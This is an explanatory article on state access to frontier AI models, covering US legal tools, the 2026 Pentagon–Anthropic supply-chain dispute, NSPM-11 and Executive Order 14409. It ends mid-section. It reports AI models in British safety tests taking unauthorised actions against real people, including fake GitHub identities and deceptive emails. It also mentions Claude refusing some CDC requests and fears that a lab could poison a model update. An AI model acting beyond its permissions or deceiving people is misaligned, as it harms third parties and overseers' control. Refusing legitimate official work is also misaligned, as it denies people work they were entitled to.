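# Government Access to Private AI Models and State-Led AI Development

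## What government access and state-led AI development mean

Government access to private AI models covers the ways a state uses, tests or controls AI systems that companies have built. In state-led AI development, the state itself pays for, directs or carries out the building. Both subjects centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on the frontier labs that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab trains a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips. The computing capacity this takes is called "compute". Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so they are worth stealing, and a government that wants a model for itself has a fairly specific thing to ask for.

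### Who builds the models, and with whose money

Companies build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them alone, academia produced one, companies and universities produced five together, and two were classed as "other". The count has no category for governments. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advance, citations or historical interest, so the list doesn't cover every model. If anything, it understates companies' lead at the frontier, since they also carry out the largest training runs.

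The money is mostly private too, at least in the United States. Quartz, summarising the same index, put private AI investment at $285.9 billion there and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes state-backed investment funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Data centres cost even more. In March 2026, S&P Global (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft planned $495 billion in capital spending for the year, 61% more than in 2025. By the spring, the total including Meta was heading for $725 billion, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). By comparison, the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included about $30 billion for all uses of the Defense Production Act, the main American law for expanding defence industry.

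Unlike AI, nuclear weapons and space flight began as government programmes. The American government founded and funded them and was their only customer. Private contractors did much of the work, but officials decided what to build and needed no one's permission to use it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws this contrast and also lists telecommunications among the technologies with heavy state involvement. Telecommunications fits less well but may be the closer precedent for AI, because a private company, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network under regulation for much of the twentieth century.

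Private labs build AI models before the government gets involved. By then, a lab already has investors, foreign customers and its own rules about what the model may do. The same model that drafts a sales letter can look for flaws in a power company's software, and there is no separate military version that the state can keep to itself. The government therefore has to buy access, ask for it or compel the lab to provide it.

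### Four things a government may want

A government may want to use an AI model, inspect it, decide on its release, or own or build it. In much of the debate, the word "nationalisation" covers all of these. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sensibly objects that the word obscures separate questions about who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. A hypothetical company, Ridgeway, with one frontier model due for launch in June, helps show how these questions differ.

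After the launch, the tax authority buys a subscription. Its staff send questions to Ridgeway's servers and receive answers through a connection known as an API. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. The state can now use the model, but it first saw the model when everyone else did, holds no copy of the weights, and must follow Ridgeway's terms like any other customer. An army that wants the model on a classified network needs deeper access, usually a copy on machines it trusts. A contract still governs that access, and Ridgeway may include a term that forbids using the model to choose targets.

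A government can inspect a model without buying it. Suppose that in April Ridgeway gives a government testing institute pre-release access by letting it use the unreleased model for a month. The testers try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or the design of a pathogen, and they report the results. Ridgeway reads the report and launches in June anyway, because nobody has the power to stop it. Officials have good reason to want early access. Stanford HAI found that the developers of several of the most resource-intensive models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or training time.

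Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is released. An official could hold it without having used the model. For example, a government acting on an intelligence tip could forbid Ridgeway to serve customers abroad. It would be making a major commercial decision for the company, even if no agency had tested the model or bought a subscription and private investors held all the shares.

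A government can own part of an AI company without gaining access to its models or control over its decisions. If the treasury buys a tenth of Ridgeway in non-voting shares, taxpayers receive a tenth of any dividends, but the treasury gets no copy of the weights, no early test and no say over what Ridgeway does in June. A state can also build AI without owning any company, by hiring researchers, filling a national laboratory with chips and training its own model while Ridgeway continues its own work.

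In practice, any one of the four can lead to another. A state with all the voting shares can appoint directors who will grant it the rest. Testers who find something alarming will want someone to act on it, and a lab that depends on the government for contracts, power-line permits and export licences may not feel free to refuse. The result is de facto licensing, a legally voluntary system that developers cannot in practice refuse. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials already expect early access to advanced models, whatever the law requires.

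### From voluntary testing to a centralised project

State involvement runs from arrangements a lab can ignore to ones that leave no independent lab at all.

| Form of involvement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | A lab lends officials a model before launch and may disregard what they find. |
| Reporting duties | The law obliges a lab to disclose large training runs, test results or incidents. |
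| Priority contracts | The lab must accept government orders and serve them ahead of other customers. |
| Release controls | Officials can delay a launch, restrict it to approved users or stop it. |
| Equity | The state holds shares in the lab, with or without votes. |
| Soft nationalisation | State control grows through contracts, security rules, reporting duties and similar tools, while the company stays privately owned. |
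| Nationalisation | The state takes ownership of a private company or of its assets, such as weights and data centres. |
| Centralised project | A single programme under direct state control does the country's most advanced AI development. |

The order is only rough, since a small state shareholding may change a lab less than a rule about foreign customers would. Nationalisation also differs from a centralised project. A state could own three labs and let them compete, or it could run one project with rented data centres and staff on loan from companies that remain private.

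The Cairo Review expects the United States to move along the range in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which certain training runs and deployments need state approval. The third is operational integration, in which labs do classified work and the government directs some of their capacity. It expects hard nationalisation to become a serious option only if these stages disappoint or after a crisis. Visibility comes before permission because officials can't control training runs they don't know about. Events have not strictly followed this order, however. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, a second-stage measure, while the federal testing that belongs to the first stage was still voluntary.

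China's approach needs a different term, "state steering", because officials there can direct private firms without owning them, through planning, procurement, licences and the allocation of resources.

### The American legal tools

The mildest tool is an ordinary contract, since a lab that rejects the terms loses only the sale. A government can refuse to buy unless the seller agrees to terms on how to guard the weights, where the model runs, and which uses the contract allows.

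Governments can also use their purchasing power to penalize a supplier by excluding it. Officials declare the supplier a security risk and bar its products from government systems, and contractors may have to remove those products from their own government work. Such rules grew largely out of worries about foreign suppliers, such as Huawei and the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky. An excluded American lab might lose more private business than federal business, because many of its private customers also sell to the government and would rather avoid the risk of using its products.

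Export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to AI companies because they employ many foreign-born researchers. The US government has used these controls since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China. If applied to a model, they would give the government a form of release authority, because it could decide whether people who are not American may have access.

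Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, after the outbreak of the Korean War, and modelled it on the emergency laws of the Second World War (Congressional Research Service, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Three of its seven original titles remain in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Title III provides loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various smaller powers. All of these powers depend on a link to "national defense", a term that Congress has broadened over the years to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

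Priority orders are routine. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon puts a priority rating into virtually every eligible contract. A "DO" order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a "DX" order, which few programmes get, goes ahead of both. If Ridgeway were short of computing capacity when a rated army order came in, it would have to run the army's work first, and a bank's work might have to wait. Agencies used Title I at least 73 times for the COVID-19 response between March 2020 and September 2021.

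The priority power does not cover employment contracts. A president could order Ridgeway to serve the army but could not use this law to stop its researchers from quitting, and without them the order would lose value within months. The law's text refers to "materials, services, and facilities", which easily includes access to an existing model or time in a data centre. An order to retrain a model to do something its maker forbids fits that wording less well and would probably be challenged in court.

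Presidents have also used the act to obtain information. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The act is broad but temporary, and it is close to expiry. A stopgap law moves its end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law on 2 September. The act has lapsed before, including from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under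 certain existing ones.

Congress may also narrow the law. A House bill would extend it to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. If it passes, a president who wants priority access to a lab's computers will usually have to declare an emergency first. This requirement would limit the power somewhat, although presidents have declared many emergencies.

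Seizure has the weakest footing in current law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills on his own authority. Congress could authorize seizure in a new statute, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners just compensation. According to the Cairo Review, seizure would also raise disputes over liability, intellectual property and antitrust that probably could not be settled quickly.

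Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities across the economy. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project could use this power to claim so much compute that nobody outside it could train a frontier model, even though the labs would remain privately owned. A literal reading of the statute appears to permit this, Hastings-Woodhouse writes, but its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The president would have to find that the material was scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity might be easy to show, since S&P Global found that demand for AI capacity was outpacing supply. But no president has taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, and it would be bold to revive the power by using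 it on the country's most valuable industry.

### The two questions

Will governments accelerate AI development or take control of it, and should they?

Acceleration and control need not go together. A state can speed up the labs' work with permits, electricity and large orders while leaving every decision to them. It can also delay a launch without speeding up research. The legal tools available directly affect how likely it is to do either. In the United States, they make it easy for the president to have government orders filled first or to restrict exports, but hard to take over a company.

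Whether a government should take over AI development is a harder question, partly because the answer depends on disputed facts. One is whether labs can keep their models secure. The research organisation RAND concluded that they may be unable to protect model weights from a determined foreign state without government help, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as a reason the private sector may not cope alone. The finding is a good argument for guards and secure buildings but a weaker one for public ownership, since a government can protect a company it does not own. Another disputed point is how a takeover would affect the work if researchers can leave and the programme's leaders believe they are in a race. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea, but warns that a careless or insecure one could damage national security more than leaving development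 with private companies.

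## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the memorandum on national-security access

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused. Within about a week, officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, declared the company a security risk and resumed negotiations. Judges have since had to decide how far the government may penalize a supplier that rejects its terms. In June, President Trump made the Pentagon's position the policy of every national security agency.

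### Claude in classified systems

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, which it accessed through other contractors' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account of what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), signed on 27 August. By then the two sides no longer disputed most of the facts.

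Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of government vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies got contracts of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what military users typed, so it would probably never have found out about a violation.

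In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

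Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. His argument for the limit on surveillance was mainly legal. He wrote to the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, in ways that existing laws did not anticipate. He also offered more than once to help the military move to another supplier.

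### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

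The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed this out the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, and Lin later counted it as evidence against the government.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The following afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both hold military contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on. By then, Lawfare noted, the administration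 had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off Claude within hours or days of the order. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on the 4th. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

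### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018, and each has its own route of appeal. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, in a federal district court in California and in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

Lin, who heard the California case, blocked the government's measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's evidence that Anthropic posed such a risk was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The weights do not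 change on their own, and changing the model requires someone to train, test and install a new version. The government offered nothing to rebut this.

The government's lawyers then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. They also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Their case therefore rested on distrust of Anthropic, which the government attributed largely to the company's "hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. She did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers and end contracts lawfully.

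The government's continued interest in Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, further weakened its case. In April the company began giving selected organisations access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could secure their own systems. It briefed officials at several agencies and later extended access to government partners. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider use. If the reports were right, a part of the Pentagon was adopting Mythos while government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might sabotage its products.

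By contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, they acknowledged that a refusal by Anthropic had been the "impetus" for the designation (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

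On 25 September the same court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two rulings differ partly because the statutes do. The 2010 law refers to an adversary, while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government can win under the newer law without showing that a supplier is an enemy. But the courts also read the same events differently, since Lin thought the security rationale was a pretext and Katsas thought it was reasonable. They also disagree directly on the Constitution, as the D.C. majority held that Hegseth had stayed within its limits.

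At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, which weakens the majority's reasoning. Anthropic differed only in its willingness to refuse, and a company that states its refusals during contract talks is not an obvious saboteur. The government did have some evidence that a model could refuse official work, because Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. However, the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

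Critics of the ruling have focused on its breadth. Frazier (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary even though the statute itself describes the threats Congress had in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might count as one. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the lawsuit.

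On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and full courts seldom grant such requests.

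For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can use it too. This hurts Anthropic far less than Hegseth's original order would have. Anthropic's federal contracts were small compared with its total revenue, which it put at an annual rate of $14 billion in February and $47 billion in May. The boycott was the main threat to its business. According to evidence the government did not rebut, restoring the full set of measures would cut Anthropic's revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

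### What the other labs agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing angrily about a rival, hours after losing a customer, so his description deserves somewhat less weight. Rozenshtein wrote that other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

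By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, to use their products on classified networks. Hegseth's January order applied to these contracts, so the companies presumably accepted "any lawful use" terms, perhaps with assurances attached.

The military then moved its work to other models fairly quickly. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to say so. Still, the military replaced a frontier model in classified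 systems in roughly half a year, and being able to switch that quickly limits one lab's leverage over the military as long as others are willing to sell.

Michael also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever one thought of Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind the frontier, the armed forces would have too.

### Can the Defense Production Act change a model or its terms?

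Hegseth never issued an order under the act, so no court has ruled on what he could have demanded. In the most careful public analysis, Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the government's authority depends on exactly what it orders.

An order would be easiest to defend if it used the act's routine priority power to put the military's requests ahead of other customers'. In February, however, the Pentagon already had the service and objected to its terms, so priority was not in dispute.

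The president would need the act's broader powers to change the terms. These let him compel a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government could argue that Claude without the two limits is the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them to anyone. Regulations under the act help Anthropic a little, because a company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

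According to the court record from August, the two limits were purely contractual, so the government could have removed them by changing a document, without any engineering. But a legal order cannot make a model reliable, so if Amodei was right that Claude was not ready to control weapons, the Pentagon would have gained the right to use it for a task it does badly.

An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. A model with different trained behaviour looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the president demand products that a company does not make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that Congress should have spelled out such a power if it meant to grant one. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have read the act more broadly. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical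 of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes. But the act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, and government lawyers could argue that retraining qualifies.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request because the FBI was asking for authority Congress had chosen not to give. The Defense Production Act expressly authorizes the government to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger position than the FBI had. But it would face the objection that choosing what values to train into a model is a form of expression protected by the First Amendment, a question courts have not settled.

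An order to change the model, or even just the terms, would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA", according to an expert quoted by Courthouse News.

A retraining order would also be hard to enforce. The act's priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the researchers could quit. Those who stayed could do mediocre work, and officials would struggle to prove it. The Pentagon told the California court that it feared a poisoned update from Anthropic, and it would have more reason to fear one from a company forced to do the work.

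The act can be useful as a threat even if the government's power under it is uncertain. Ignoring an order is a crime, so a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene within days. Many companies would settle before it came to that. Anthropic did not, which suggests that the threat works less well on a firm with plenty of other customers and a public commitment to defend. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would break the bipartisan support needed to renew it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that Trump still counted the act among his existing powers to rein in AI.

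### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), better known as NSPM-11, on 5 June, while both lawsuits were pending. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. It binds agencies, not companies, so labs will mostly encounter it in the wording of contracts.

| What Trump ordered | Who is responsible | Due in 2026 |
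|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September |
| Plan secure computing facilities and a test range | White House science adviser and budget director | 3 September |
| Issue a classified annex | Not specified | 3 September |
| Speed up purchases of advanced models from several vendors | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | 3 October |
| Form security partnerships with willing companies | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director and NSA | 3 October |
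| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Federal personnel director | 3 October |
| End contracts with companies that repeatedly defy the policy | Heads of the relevant agencies | No date |

Trump's memorandum requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It gives agencies no new power to take a model from an unwilling lab, and refers to "partnerships with industry". Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier, covers access to models before their public release.

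The procurement order sensibly aims to close the gap between the AI the public can buy and the AI officials have at work. Part of that gap has little to do with the labs, and faster contracts alone will not fix it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

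If Congress funds them, the planned computing facilities would let agencies run large models in secure buildings and depend less on a supplier's servers. Trump allowed agencies to develop AI themselves where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, but he treated this as the exception. The expert reserve would also rely on people outside government, who would help "as needed". The memorandum does not specify their number, pay or legal status.

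Under the security partnerships, agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and protect data centres. RAND thought labs might need this kind of help to guard their weights.

The provision closest to the Anthropic dispute is the bar on outside control. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The technical part is easy to satisfy for a model installed on the military's own machines, and on the evidence in the California case, Anthropic already satisfied it. It is harder to satisfy for a model that a lab serves from its own data centre, since the lab could switch it off. An agency could also read "prevent use" as forbidding any contract term that rules out a lawful mission, which would make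 Hegseth's demand a condition of selling to any national security agency.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. The requirement covers subcontractors, and waivers last no more than a year. Ending a contract is much milder than blacklisting a company. It is also legally safer, because the government can generally cancel a contract for its own convenience without accusing the supplier of anything, and Lin left that right intact.

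The clearest progress since June has been in using several vendors. By the end of August the Pentagon had added government versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, and by September most classified work had moved to Anthropic's competitors. Trump's memorandum accounts for only part of this progress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on it lists the eight classified-network agreements among his achievements, but the Pentagon announced those in May, and the move away from Claude began with Hegseth's order in March.

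### Who should decide what is lawful use

The argument for the Pentagon starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar point after the April ruling, saying that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company".

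Embedding is the strongest part of this argument, because a commander who has built a plan around Claude cannot pause to consult a supplier's lawyers. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed to him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If his account is accurate, the arrangement was a bad one for a war, and the Pentagon was right to reject it. His other example is weaker. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection, and nobody tried to stop the use.

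Anthropic could withhold its own product, but the Pentagon replaced it within months, so "veto" is still a poor word for the power Anthropic had. The word would fit better if every frontier lab refused the same use, or if one lab were far ahead of the rest, because a government would then have to persuade the labs, compel them or build its own model.

The accountability argument also depends on who writes the law. Congress has passed few rules for military AI. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, and in the June memorandum Trump told Hegseth to revise it. Federal agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble such records into profiles of millions of people. A promise to stay within the law therefore gives less protection than it seems to, since the executive branch writes some of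 the relevant rules and interprets many of the others, often in secret. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress set the limits, which would answer both Thayer's and Amodei's objections, but Congress has not done so.

Anthropic's two limits deserve different degrees of deference. A manufacturer usually knows better than its customer where a product fails, and a warning that Claude cannot safely choose targets is like an aircraft maker's warning about maximum speed. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Its claim to set that limit rests on a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse work it thinks is wrong.

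Contract terms offer little protection against abuse. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so the limits worked only if officials chose to respect them. The limits might have given a reluctant officer a reason to object, or a whistleblower a breach to report, but they would not have stopped a determined administration, which could in any case turn to another lab.

No judge in either case held that the Pentagon must buy from a company whose terms it dislikes, but it is still unsettled what else the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses its demands. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties warned the court in October that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing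 Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both the former officials and Anthropic have an interest in making the ruling sound as broad as possible, and the exclusion it upheld covers only Pentagon work. Anthropic can bear that exclusion with $47 billion in annual revenue, but a smaller company that depends on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

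## Executive Order 14409 and government access to models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Unlike the dispute over Claude, which concerned a product the military already had, the order concerns models that nobody outside the lab has used yet. It created a voluntary process through which a developer can give the government pre-release access for up to 30 days. Officials finished the detailed rules by August but have refused to publish them, so outsiders know them mainly through leaks and a lawsuit.

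### Earlier reporting and testing

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to give the government information, but not the model itself. The duty began at 10²⁶ training operations, a threshold that several later bills also use, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A company could work out before training whether it would cross that threshold. Some conservatives objected less to the reporting than to its legal basis. In January 2024 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for records that would explain why the administration had used emergency powers to regulate AI (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024). Trump revoked the order a year later, which ended the duty.

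Voluntary testing of AI models continued after the change of president. Since 2024 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). The American government therefore already had pre-release access to the leading closed models a month before Trump's order. However, CAISI could not delay a launch, and its findings gave a model no legal status.

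Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work under its own voluntary arrangements, and in 2024 it tested a version of Claude jointly with the American institute before release. During the British institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. A government that wants to test hacking ability has to create similar conditions, so it also has to be good at containing the models it tests.

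### How Mythos Preview led to the order

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders, under the name Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from public sale because of its hacking ability, and the restricted release gave those defenders a head start on attackers. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

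The law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote that month that models such as Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT 5.4-Cyber had "burst into the public conversation". The models also exposed a gap in policy. Anthropic alone had decided who would get a head start on defence, and the next lab with such a model might choose worse or sell it to everyone at once. Trump's order adopted Glasswing's basic idea of early access for defenders and added a role for officials, who see the model first and help choose who sees it next.

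Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May in front of technology executives but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object. Trump said he was worried about weakening America's lead in technology. Politico also reported that the top chief executives could not attend. Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

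The leaked draft contradicts The Next Web's description of its 90-day review as mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* quotes a clause from the draft that rules out mandatory licensing, and the signed order contains the same clause. The industry's objections therefore gained it time but did not free it from a mandate, since the draft did not impose one.

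### One model's way through the process

Suppose Ridgeway, the imaginary lab, finishes a new model in September 2026 and notices that it is unusually good at breaking into test networks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Ridgeway ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model".

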